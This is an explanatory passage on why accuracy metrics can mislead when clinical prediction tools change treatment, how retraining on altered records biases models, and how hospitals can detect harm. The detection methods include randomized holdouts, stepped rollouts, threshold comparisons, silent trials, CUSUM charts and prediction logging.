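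One hospital is short of intensive care beds but used to find one for every patient who deteriorated. Its doctors now take the flag to mean that a patient is too ill to benefit from intensive care, so they keep flagged patients on the ward, and 60 of them die instead of 40. Across all patients, flagged and unflagged, there are now 80 deaths and 120 survivors. That gives 9,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and the AUC is (60 × 80 + ½ × 4,000) / 9,600, or 0.71.

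The other hospital sends a rapid response team to every flagged patient for the first time. The team saves 20 of the 40 flagged patients who would have died. Across all patients, flagged or not, there are now 40 deaths and 160 survivors, which make 6,400 pairs of one death and one survivor. The AUC is (20 × 80 + ½ × 3,200) / 6,400, or 0.50.

| | Flagged patients who die | Unflagged patients who die | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
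|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before staff see the flags | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 67% | 40% | 0.62 |
| Flagged patients lose intensive care | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 75% | 60% | 0.71 |
| Flagged patients get a response team | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% | 20% | 0.50 |

All three measures of accuracy, shown in the last three columns, improve at the hospital where the tool caused 20 more deaths and get worse at the hospital where it prevented 20. A manager who saw only those columns would keep the tool at the first hospital and remove it from the second.

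### When harm leaves discrimination intact

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a model can stay accurate while it harms patients. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse than under the previous way of choosing treatment. A model that is both is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. The hypothetical radiotherapy model described earlier is one. Its predictions led doctors to withhold radiation from the patients with fast-growing tumours, whom radiation helped most.

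The proof covers a simple setting. The model sorts patients into two groups by one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is fast-growing. Before deployment, doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat only one of the groups, and the proportion of patients in each group stays the same. The model then does harm if, and only if, doctors withdraw the treatment from a group that benefited from it or start giving it to a group that it injures.

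Since only one group's treatment changes, a rise in the AUC means the gap between the two groups' outcomes has widened, and we can tell which group's changed. The result depends on whom the hospital chooses to treat and on how it treated patients before.

| Whom doctors treat after deployment | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
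| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital that rations beds is in the top row, and the hospital with the response team is in the bottom row. A rising AUC is a bad sign in half of the rows and a good sign in the other half, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how treatment changed.

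These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on old records, so a model that passed every validation study can do harm in this way as easily as a poor one. The researchers calculated results for a range of treatment effects and found harmful self-fulfilling cases without assuming extreme effects. In some cases the harm raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment was beneficial on average.

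In real wards, doctors rarely treat everybody or nobody before a tool arrives, and a sepsis score draws on dozens of measurements. The researchers leave those cases to future work, and they recommend the table only for reviewing a tool that a hospital has already deployed without proper testing. The proof shows that a tool can be unsafe even if its AUC stays steady or rises, but not how often such harm occurs. The radiotherapy example and the calculations are both hypothetical.

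### Why steady calibration is not reassuring either

Both hospitals' policies do affect calibration. Suppose the model predicted a 40% risk of death for flagged patients and 20% for the others, which matched the old records. Once the policies are in place, the 40% prediction is wrong at both hospitals, because 60% of flagged patients die at the one that rations beds and 20% at the one with the response team.

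Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, in each group of patients, either doctors treat patients as they did before or the change in treatment has no effect on the group's outcomes. A tool that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore been useless for treatment decisions, although hospitals might easily take its calibration as proof of quality.

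"No effect" here means no average effect within each group, and an average can hide deaths, as in the earlier comparison of two treatments. If the response team saved ten flagged patients and its treatment killed ten others, the AUC would stay at 0.62 and calibration would be perfect.

The usual remedy for lost calibration is to adjust the predictions to match recent outcomes. At the hospital that rations beds, this would raise the predicted risk for flagged patients from 40% to 60%. The model would then be calibrated again, and its higher predictions would seem to justify withholding the beds.

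### When a good alert looks like a bad one

Conversely, a model can look inaccurate because it helps patients. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that warns when a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never falls. Each of these warnings looks like a false alarm in the record, so the model appears to produce more false alarms when the treatment works better.

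*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem confounding medical interventions. The treatment is a confounder because it depends on the prediction and also affects the outcome, so simply comparing predictions with outcomes mixes the model's quality with the treatment's effect.

In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured how large the distortion can be. They took a published model and its patient data, relabelled some of the flagged but untreated patients as treated, and erased the bad outcome for some of those who had had one. The AUC dropped sharply as they raised the two proportions towards 100%, although the model's predictions stayed the same. In another simulation, alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points.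 The observed positive predictive value then differed from its true value by about 65%, and sensitivity by about 40%.

These sizes depend on proportions that the researchers chose, and a real hospital would not know its own. The researchers also assumed that a prediction affects care only when it triggers an alert. If so, the share of unflagged patients who stay well remains a fair measure of the model, as in the two-hospital example, where it is 80% throughout. But the assumption fails for the man with early sepsis described earlier, whose nurse checked his low score and decided to wait.

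A hospital that misreads the drop in accuracy may withdraw a useful alert. It may also retrain the model, which can do more lasting damage.

### What the next model learns from altered records

Retraining means fitting the model again to newer records, which include the effects of the old model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission. The first model predicts a higher risk for patients on the drug, so doctors take them off it and admissions fall. A second model, trained on who was taking the drug at the start and who was later admitted, links the drug to little extra risk. If it replaces the first model, doctors lose the warning that had protected their patients.

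Repeatedly retraining a model on records affected by its own predictions can make those predictions swing up and down before they settle. Suppose 60% of a group of patients would die without extra treatment. Doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher, which lowers the actual risk by 5 percentage points for every 10 points of predicted risk. The first model predicts 60%, and the extra treatment reduces deaths to 30%. The second model learns from those records and predicts 30%, so doctors do less and 45% die. The third predicts 45%, which leads to 37.5% dying, and later models settle at 40%.

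At that point in this invented example, 40% of patients die, as predicted, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The first model predicted twice as many deaths as occurred, but using it kept deaths down to 30%, so the accurate model is more dangerous for patients.

If doctors responded twice as strongly, the predictions would never settle. The first model would predict a 60% risk of death, and treatment would prevent every death. The second would predict 0%, so nobody would get extra treatment and 60% would die. The third would then predict 60% again. Liley and colleagues proved that successive models either converge or swing between two values, depending on how strongly the score affects treatment and how much treatment changes the risk. They assumed that each new model replaces the last and is trained only on the latest records, and that doctors keep responding in the same way. A hospital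 that pools many years of data would see smaller swings, and doctors would probably notice a score that fell from 60% to 0%.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated retraining on records from 31,269 intensive care stays in Boston, where about 10% of patients died. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor believed it, the patient got palliative care and died, so the prediction was recorded as correct. After each retraining, they reset the alert threshold so that it flagged 20% of recorded survivors. The share of false alarms on clean test data rose with each update, while the AUC stayed level. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but the threshold fell because patients who died as a result of its wrong predictions no longer counted as survivors.

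In the same simulations, a model that was never updated eventually did better than one updated on the altered records. False alarms rose more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the prediction. The researchers rightly call their analysis a worst case, since doctors do not normally stop treatment because of a single score. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, describes the end point of such updating as a model that predicts its own earlier outputs instead of what happens to patients.

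Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, assumed more hopefully that staff act on some correct warnings and prevent the outcome. Their preprint used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, staff prevented 5% of the deaths that an intensive care model had correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag, fell from 44% to 27%. The drop is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, perhaps partly because the researchers also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had rightly called low-risk, to represent neglect.

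Using one model can also make another perform worse. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney-injury model whose warnings prevented some deaths, then trained a new model to predict death from the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When staff acted successfully on half of the correct kidney warnings, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would hardly notice the extra false alarms.

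The two groups' simulations predict opposite errors because they started from opposite assumptions. If wrong predictions kill patients, later models overestimate the danger, but if correct predictions save patients, retrained models tend to underestimate it. A hospital may have both problems at once, in different groups of patients. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate overestimation with an invented patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone below 10%. Patients like this one die without it, so the next version of the model predicts a 0% chance.

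One remedy is to exclude patients from the training data if a prediction changed their care. When Adam and colleagues excluded every flagged patient, they recovered most of the lost accuracy. Vaid and colleagues had less success, especially when staff acted on many predictions. To exclude only the patients whose care changed, a hospital would need a record of which predictions its staff had acted on. None of these studies followed a real hospital through several rounds of retraining, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

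### How far the argument reaches

These effects occur only when predictions change what staff do. Suppose the doctors who ration beds withheld them from only a quarter of flagged patients. There would be five extra deaths instead of 20, and the AUC would rise from 0.62 to 0.64. If the response team reached only a quarter of flagged patients, it would save five, and the AUC would fall to 0.59. Chance could easily produce changes of this size. Many real alerts have weak effects on treatment. In the Connecticut and Rhode Island trial, for example, kidney alerts raised the share of patients with fluid orders by less than four percentage points. Where staff ignore most alerts, we can still learn a good deal about the model from its accuracy after deployment.

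The treatment must also be able to change the outcome the model predicts. Stroke software looks for an artery that is already blocked, and later treatment can't change what the scan showed. Vaid and colleagues make this point about diagnostic models in general. Such a tool's measured accuracy stays trustworthy after deployment, but the tool can still injure patients by delaying or misdirecting treatment. Sepsis alerts are harder to classify. They can't undo an infection, but they may prompt the orders that researchers count as signs of sepsis, as in the validation of Epic's second model.

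Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies seem most likely where doctors withhold or withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis, as in decisions about ECMO, scarce intensive care beds or life support. A sepsis alert usually leads doctors to give high-risk patients more treatment. Harm would raise the alert's AUC only if that treatment made flagged patients worse on average, which is unlikely if most of them benefit from antibiotics. The greater danger is that these alerts lead to injuries in a minority, such as patients with heart failure, that would not show up in the average.

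### What accuracy monitoring can still catch

Defenders of accuracy monitoring can reply that many failures have nothing to do with performativity. If a laboratory switches from reporting creatinine in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, the numbers become about 88 times larger, and a kidney model may flag nearly every patient. A hospital that tracks its inputs and alert counts will notice the change before any patient's outcome is known.

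Monitoring can also detect changes in the patients themselves. Feng and colleagues tested a method that follows only patients who received standard care, because no extra treatment had altered their outcomes. When they applied it to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model stayed well calibrated when they kept retraining it. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts at emergency triage whether a patient will need a hospital bed. Its performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, and retraining it every six months raised its average AUC over six years from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining was safe here because the model ran only in a simulation and could not affect who got a bed.

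This reply is right, and hospitals should keep monitoring accuracy. But the method becomes weaker as staff rely more on the model. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the risk then changed mainly among those patients. The alarm came much later than when doctors ignored the model, because few high-risk patients were left untreated for the method to monitor.

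A drop in accuracy can therefore mean that the data are faulty, the patients have changed or the treatment is working. Retraining makes sense only in the first two cases, and only after someone has repaired any faulty data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) lists telling a change in patients from the model's own effect as a problem that still needs research. A hospital can start by checking whether treatments and deaths changed along with the accuracy. At the hospital with the response team, the AUC would be 0.50, but the inputs would be steady and 20 fewer flagged patients would die. Deaths can also fall because later patients are less ill, and to rule that out the hospital needs a comparison with similar patients whose predictions staff never saw.

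## How can harm be detected across many patients?

To find out whether a tool harms patients, a hospital has to compare patients whose predictions staff saw with similar patients whose predictions staff didn't see. It can choose the second group at random, or it can use patients who were on wards without the tool, just below the alert threshold, or treated before the tool arrived. Random selection is the most reliable method but the hardest to arrange.

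### Showing the alert to a random half of patients

In the strongest design, which the kidney-alert trial used, the computer displays the alert for a random half of flagged patients and hides it for the others. The hospital then compares deaths in the two groups. Because patients are assigned at random, the groups differ only by chance in how ill they are at the start, even in ways the health record doesn't capture.

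The comparison should leave out patients the model never flagged, since they would get no alert in either group. If the model flags one patient in ten, and the alerts raise the death rate among flagged patients by 2 percentage points, the difference across all patients is only 0.2 points, which is much harder to detect.

This design assumes that one patient's alert has no effect on another patient. But false alerts can take staff away from others on the ward, including patients whose own alerts are hidden from staff. The resulting deaths occur in both groups, so the comparison misses them. A hospital can detect these deaths by randomizing whole wards and counting deaths among all patients on each ward, flagged or not. But patients on one ward share the same staff and routines, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated patients. If 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between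 wards, and each ward contributes 100 patients, the trial needs about twice as many patients as one that randomizes individual patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of flagged patients die without alerts and 12% die with them. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none. The number of patients they need in each group is roughly

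n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The square brackets measure how much the number of deaths varies by chance. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, this gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 patients per group. A hospital that flags 10 new patients a day and withholds half of the alerts would need a little over two years. By then, the alerts would have killed about 77 people.

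Smaller effects take much longer to detect, because halving the difference between the death rates roughly quadruples the number of patients.

| Death rate without and with alerts | Share of alerts withheld | Flagged patients needed in total | Time at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | Half | 7,700 | 2 years |
| 10% and 12% | One in ten | 20,000 | 5½ years |
| 10% and 11% | Half | 29,500 | 8 years |
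| 10% and 10.5% | Half | 115,000 | 32 years |

An alert that kills one in every 200 flagged patients, as in the last row, could therefore stay in use at a single hospital for decades without anyone being able to prove the harm from death rates there.

### Faster outcomes and pooled hospitals

A hospital can detect harm sooner by counting something that happens earlier or more often than death. In their paper on hospital quality improvement, Feng and colleagues suggest that a team monitoring a model of 30-day survival could check how well it predicts 5-day survival. A hospital can also count injuries. Suppose a sepsis alert harms patients by leading clinicians to give too much fluid, and the share of patients who develop fluid in the lungs rises from 10% to 16%. The hospital could detect this increase with about 490 patients per group, which would take just over three months.

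An early outcome may not track the one that matters. In the kidney-alert trial, doctors ordered fluids for slightly more patients in the alert group, but this did not explain the deaths. In the trial of CONCERN, the tool based on nurses' record-keeping, transfers to intensive care rose while deaths fell. A hospital that counted transfers as harm might have switched off a tool that was probably saving lives. Feng and colleagues reply that an early outcome needn't be a perfect substitute if it only prompts an investigation, because a false alarm then does little harm. This seems right for deciding when to investigate, but a hospital should still follow deaths before it concludes that a tool is safe.

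Pooling data from several hospitals can also save time. Ten hospitals that each flag 10 patients a day could finish the two-year trial in 11 weeks. But the pooled result is an average, and hospitals respond to alerts differently. If the alerts raise the death rate by 2 points at two of the hospitals and do nothing at the other eight, the average rise is 0.4 points. The ten hospitals would need nearly five years to detect that average rise, while either affected hospital could detect its own rise in two years. Hospitals may also record complications differently or set different alert thresholds, which adds error. The hospitals should therefore report their individual results as well as the pooled result.

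A tool's manufacturer is well placed to combine data from many hospitals, but it would be judging its own product. Feng and colleagues prefer that an independent body run the monitoring, perhaps by extending the system that US regulators use to watch for harm from drugs.

### A small permanent holdout

A tool can become harmful after its trial ends, for example because of a software update or a change in the treatment protocol. To detect such harm, the hospital can use a permanent holdout, hiding the alerts for a small random share of patients for as long as it uses the tool. The comparison and its assumptions are the same as in a trial.

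With a small holdout, the number of avoidable deaths depends on whether the tool helps or harms. If the holdout is one patient in ten, detecting a rise in the death rate from 10% to 12% takes five and a half years. By then, about 18,000 patients would have had harmful alerts, and about 360 of them would have died as a result, compared with 77 in the trial that withheld half. If the alerts instead lowered the death rate from 12% to 10%, about 45 patients would die because their alerts were withheld before the hospital detected the benefit, again compared with 77. A hospital that knows little about a tool therefore has good reason to start by withholding half of the alerts, and to shrink the holdout as evidence of benefit builds up.

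Researchers first proposed holdouts for a different purpose, retraining a model on records that its own predictions have not altered. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with a high score get aspirin, which lowers their risk. Staff would not calculate a score for women in the holdout and would follow the best practice available without one. Researchers would then retrain the model on these women's records only.

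The researchers also worked out how large such a holdout should be. If it is too small, the next model is inaccurate and everyone suffers, but every extra woman in the holdout misses the benefit of the score. They proved that, with a well-chosen size, the total harm grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients would lead to four times the harm. Under the alternatives they considered, the harm eventually grows in proportion to N.

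Their proof assumes that a more accurate score always does more good, so it doesn't cover a tool that predicts accurately but harms patients. Unlike their holdout, one for detecting harm also requires the software to calculate but hide the scores of held-out patients. Otherwise, the hospital can't tell which of these patients the tool would have flagged.

### Is it ethical to withhold an alert?

One objection to using a holdout is that a patient in it may deteriorate while the tool's warning is hidden from staff. Emergency patients are often too ill to consent to this risk. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the problem using four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating them fairly. Feng and colleagues point out that hospital quality-improvement projects normally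 consider only minor departures from standard care.

Defenders of holdouts reply that nobody knows whether held-out patients are worse off until someone measures it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of early warning scores that found only one trial randomizing individual patients, and that trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney-alert trial, patients without alerts fared better than those with them. Held-out patients also still receive ordinary care, since nurses check on them and doctors can diagnose sepsis without an alert.

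Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout, because a holdout limits the harm from missing or poor predictions to a few patients, while a model that is never properly updated gives poor predictions to everyone.

The defenders have the better argument for most tools in current use, because few have shown a benefit in a randomized trial. Their argument is weaker for a tool with good evidence of benefit, such as CONCERN. A hospital using such a tool would probably give worse care to the patients whose alerts it withheld, so it would need a specific reason to think that the effect had changed. One compromise is to withhold alerts only for patients with scores near the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, and to show every alert for patients with very high scores. But the hospital would then learn nothing about whether the alerts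 harm its sickest patients.

### Switching on wards one after another

In a stepped rollout, such as the Saudi Arabian trial of sepsis screening, every ward eventually gets the tool, but in random order. Suppose eight wards join in pairs, three months apart. After four months, four wards have the tool and four don't, so researchers can compare the two sets of wards in the same season. They can also compare each ward's results before and after it got the tool.

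Researchers must assume that deaths would have risen or fallen by similar amounts on all wards if nobody had introduced the tool. They must also assume that staff on wards without the tool don't change their habits because of it, although a nurse who works on several wards may well do so. Managers may find a staggered rollout easier to accept than a permanent holdout, because it only delays the alerts. But once the last pair of wards has joined, no ward is left for comparison, so the rollout can't reveal whether a software update makes the tool dangerous a year later.

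Stanford Hospital in California also introduced a deterioration alert ward by ward, on three dates in 2021. Gallo and colleagues used the alert threshold to measure its effect, rather than the order in which wards received it.

### Just above and just below the threshold

The alert at Stanford used the Epic Deterioration Index, which runs from 0 to 100. When a score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. Patients scoring just above and just below 65 are about equally ill, so if outcomes jump at that score, the alert is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, because they fit a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the lines.

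The study covered 9,938 patients, 963 of whom had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. Among patients at the threshold, the alert lowered the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). When the researchers also analyzed patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the interval included zero.

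This design assumes that patients on either side of the threshold are alike and that nobody manipulates the scores. The researchers partly tested both assumptions. Patients did not bunch on one side of 65, and their age and other illnesses did not change abruptly there. The researchers also ran the same analysis on 1,731 patients whose scores the software had calculated without issuing alerts. The gap in this group was 2.7 points in the opposite direction but compatible with chance, as expected if the alert caused the improvement in the main analysis.

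The result does not rule out serious harm. The alert may have changed staff's decisions about calling the response team or transferring patients without changing how ill the patients became. The estimated effect on deaths was a fall of 0.4 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise, so the data are compatible with the alert causing one extra death for every 20 patients near the threshold.

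The design is inexpensive and withholds no alert that the hospital would otherwise show, but it uses fewer than one patient in ten and measures the effect only near a score of 65. A patient with a score of 90 may have an obvious emergency, in which case the alert adds little. Gallo and colleagues suggest moving the threshold and repeating the analysis to measure the effect at other scores. *DEPLOYR*, a description of software for running models inside the health record, also recommends threshold comparisons for alerts that appear only above a set risk.

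### Before and after

A before-and-after study, like those of COMPOSER and the Deterioration Index, needs only ordinary records, and a hospital can decide to do one after it has started using the tool. The comparison is valid only if nothing else affecting deaths changed over the same period, which is rarely true for long.

Other changes at a hospital can hide a tool's harm as easily as they can exaggerate its benefit. Suppose a hospital hires more nurses in the same year as it introduces an alert. The extra nurses lower the death rate by 2 percentage points and the alert raises it by 2. The death rate stays the same, so the hospital concludes that the alert is harmless. A sudden jump in deaths in the week the alert went live would still be a good reason to investigate, because slow changes such as hiring can't easily explain it.

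### What silent mode can and cannot reveal

Running the tool in silent mode, before anyone sees its alerts, is a good way for a hospital to find faults in the data. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney has a blockage. The AUC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in silent mode. The researchers found that the babies' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

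Silent mode can also expose mistakes in how developers chose the patients for their original tests. For example, they might have left out everyone who later moved to hospice care. On a live ward, no one can identify these patients in advance, so the software makes predictions for them too, and its accuracy may drop.

The hospital can also count the alerts before staff start receiving them. In the Boston hospitals described earlier, the silent period showed that staff would face 24 false alerts for every true one. This count only estimates the later workload, because nurses who see a high score may check the patient more often, and the extra readings can set off more alerts.

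Silent mode can't show how staff will respond to a tool's output, because they don't see it. Once they do, they may give too much fluid after a false alert, delay care after a low score or call a nurse away from another patient. A tool can therefore pass a silent test and still harm patients. Hospitals also run these tests in very different ways. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found no clear guidelines for silent tests.

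### The cumulative-sum chart

A trial usually gives its answer at the end, but a hospital wants to know soon after something goes wrong. Checking the death rate every week and reacting to each bad week would produce many false alarms. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories used before hospitals did, adds up small deviations until they become too large to blame on chance:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + deviation − allowance)

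S(t) is the running total after the latest group of patients. The deviation is the number of deaths in that group minus the number expected. The allowance is a small amount subtracted each time so that chance variation doesn't build up, and it is usually half the rise the hospital wants to detect. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period with fewer deaths than expected can't hide a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a set limit.

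If a hospital looks at flagged patients in groups of 100, expects 10 deaths in each group and wants to detect a rise to 12, the allowance is 1.

| Patients | Deaths | Deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 13 | +3 | 2 |
| 201–300 | 12 | +2 | 3 |
| 301–400 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 401–500 | 16 | +6 | 5 |

With the chart's limit set at 15, the 16 deaths in the last group do not trigger an alarm. By a standard approximation, the chart would detect a lasting rise from 10% to 12% after about 14 groups, which takes less than five months at 10 flagged patients a day. If the rate stayed at 10%, the chart would give a false alarm about once every six or seven years. A lower limit would detect harm sooner but give more false alarms.

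The chart takes five months and the trial takes two years, but the chart is faster only because it treats the expected death rate of 10% as known. If the hospital starts admitting sicker patients, the chart will raise an alarm even if the tool is harmless. If other care improves enough to offset the deaths the tool causes, the chart will not raise an alarm. A before-and-after study has the same weakness. A hospital with a holdout can avoid the problem by charting the difference in death rates between patients with and without alerts, but it then needs more patients because chance affects the death rates in both groups.

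### Charting a model when doctors act on it

A hospital may also want to chart the model's accuracy, even though treatment changes the outcomes. Feng and colleagues adapted the cumulative-sum chart for this purpose in their study of confounding medical interventions. As described earlier, their method follows only patients who received standard care.

If doctors come to trust the model and treat most high-risk patients, the untreated patients will be mostly low-risk, and the AUC among them can change even if the model is as good as before. The researchers therefore look at calibration among the untreated patients, which can stay the same even when the mix of patients changes.

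The alarm limit also changes with the mix of patients. After each patient, the software simulates many alternative histories with the same sequence of predictions but no change in the model's calibration. It sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these histories would have triggered an alarm.

The method works if either of two assumptions holds. One, called conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, those who are treated would have fared the same without treatment as those who are not. This fails if doctors decide whom to treat using something that isn't in the data, such as a patient's grey skin. Researchers can include other recorded factors that influence treatment, but nobody can check whether they have included enough.

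The alternative assumption, time-constant selection bias, is that doctors may act on unrecorded signs but the resulting distortion stays the same over time. Suppose that 40% of all patients with a certain score would have the outcome without extra treatment. Doctors treat those who look worst, so only 30% of the untreated patients have it, a gap of 10 points. If the figure among untreated patients later rises to 38% and the gap hasn't changed, the risk without extra treatment for all patients with that score has risen to 48%. The chart can detect this rise even if the size of the gap is unknown.

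This assumption fails if doctors change how they choose whom to treat. In one simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded sign just as the model deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such timing unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model failed. But doctors may well notice a series of bad predictions and start to trust their own judgement more, which would make the chart less likely to detect the failure.

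For the earlier example of nausea after surgery, the researchers used records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019. Patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. The simulated monitoring began in December 2019, with the limits set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm. The running total started to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart could not show which of these changes was responsible.

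The example shows that the method can detect a change in real records, assuming doctors' choice of treatment depended only on the predicted risk. It doesn't show that the method can detect injuries, because this chart leaves out patients who received extra treatment, such as a woman with heart failure who gets two litres of fluid after a false sepsis alert. Hospitals need a separate comparison of deaths and complications that includes treated patients.

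### Which measure to monitor

Hospitals also have to decide what counts as a failure of the model. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three criteria for a model that predicts whether a discharged patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, doctors either arrange an early follow-up appointment or don't. The criteria are causal because each one concerns what would happen to patients if doctors made a given choice, not just what happened to the patients for whom doctors made that choice.

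The simplest criterion requires that, on average, a high enough share of the model's positive and negative predictions are correct. A stricter one requires this within each of several patient groups chosen in advance. The strictest requires that the model not be overconfident in any group, for instance by predicting a 90% risk for patients whose true risk is 70%.

In simulations of a model that suddenly got worse, the check for overconfidence was consistently the best at detecting the change among the methods that corrected for doctors' decisions. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. A simple chart that ignored those decisions was the quickest when the change affected everyone, but among the slowest in some other cases. However, the results of the check for overconfidence are harder to explain to staff, and it may raise an alarm over a small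 group for whom the model was never accurate.

The researchers also tested whether randomizing which patients get an appointment helps. Unlike randomizing who gets an alert, this measures the accuracy of the predictions, not the effect of showing them. Randomization sped up detection when the model got worse at predicting outcomes for patients with an appointment, whom doctors would otherwise rarely have chosen. It slowed detection when the model got worse for patients without one, because fewer of them were left to monitor. For hospitals that can't randomize, checking ordinary records for overconfident predictions looks like a reasonable choice, but only simulations support it so far.

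### Harm in a minority of patients

A tool can help most patients and still kill some of those in a particular group. Suppose one in ten flagged patients has heart failure, and a sepsis alert raises their death rate from 10% to 20% but leaves the other patients' rate at 10%. The overall death rate rises only to 11%, and a trial at a hospital that flags 10 patients a day would need eight years to detect the increase. If the trial analysed heart failure patients separately, it would need only about 200 of them in each arm and would take 13 months.

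A hospital that checks many groups of patients is likely to find apparent harm by chance. With 20 unrelated groups and a 5% false-positive rate in each, the chance of at least one false signal is 64%. Researchers can demand stronger evidence from each group, but then real harm takes longer to detect. A better approach is to choose in advance a few groups that the tool could plausibly harm. For a sepsis alert, these would include patients with heart failure or failing kidneys.

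Few hospitals can continuously monitor a prediction tool for harm. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, met with leaders from several health systems to discuss the problem. According to IHI's *AI Monitoring*, no off-the-shelf software can yet track a model continuously and break down its results by patient group, so most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. Linking predictions to later deaths or readmissions takes time and expertise that many lack. A hospital with limited staff could start with the two or three patient groups most at risk and read the charts of those who died after an alert.

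## How can one patient's injury be traced to a prediction?

The chart of a patient who died after a sepsis alert will show her blood pressure, the fluids she received and the time of her death, but it may not show her risk score, whether anyone read the alert, or what her doctor intended to do before it appeared. Reviewers need this information to judge whether the alert caused her death or she would have died anyway, and even then they can only estimate a probability.

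### What to record with each prediction

The woman with heart failure in the earlier example received two litres of fluid after a false alert. To trace her injury to the alert, reviewers must show that somebody noticed the alert and ordered the fluid because of it, and that the fluid injured her. The hospital therefore has to record much more than the score.

| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
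|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time of each measurement | Was the score wrong because data were missing or old? |
| Model version and alert threshold | Would another version or threshold have produced the same alert? |
| Score | How close was the patient to the threshold? |
| What appeared on screen, when and to whom | Could the prediction have influenced this person at all? |
| Acknowledgement or dismissal, with the time | Did this person notice it? |
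| Orders before and after the prediction | Did treatment change afterwards, or had it already begun? |
| The clinician's own plan before seeing the prediction | What would have happened without it? |

The sequence of events can rule out an alert as the reason for a treatment. If the doctor ordered fluid at 2:05 and the alert appeared at 2:10, the alert did not prompt the order. If the doctor instead ordered the fluid at 2:15, the alert may have been the reason, but the doctor might have ordered it anyway.

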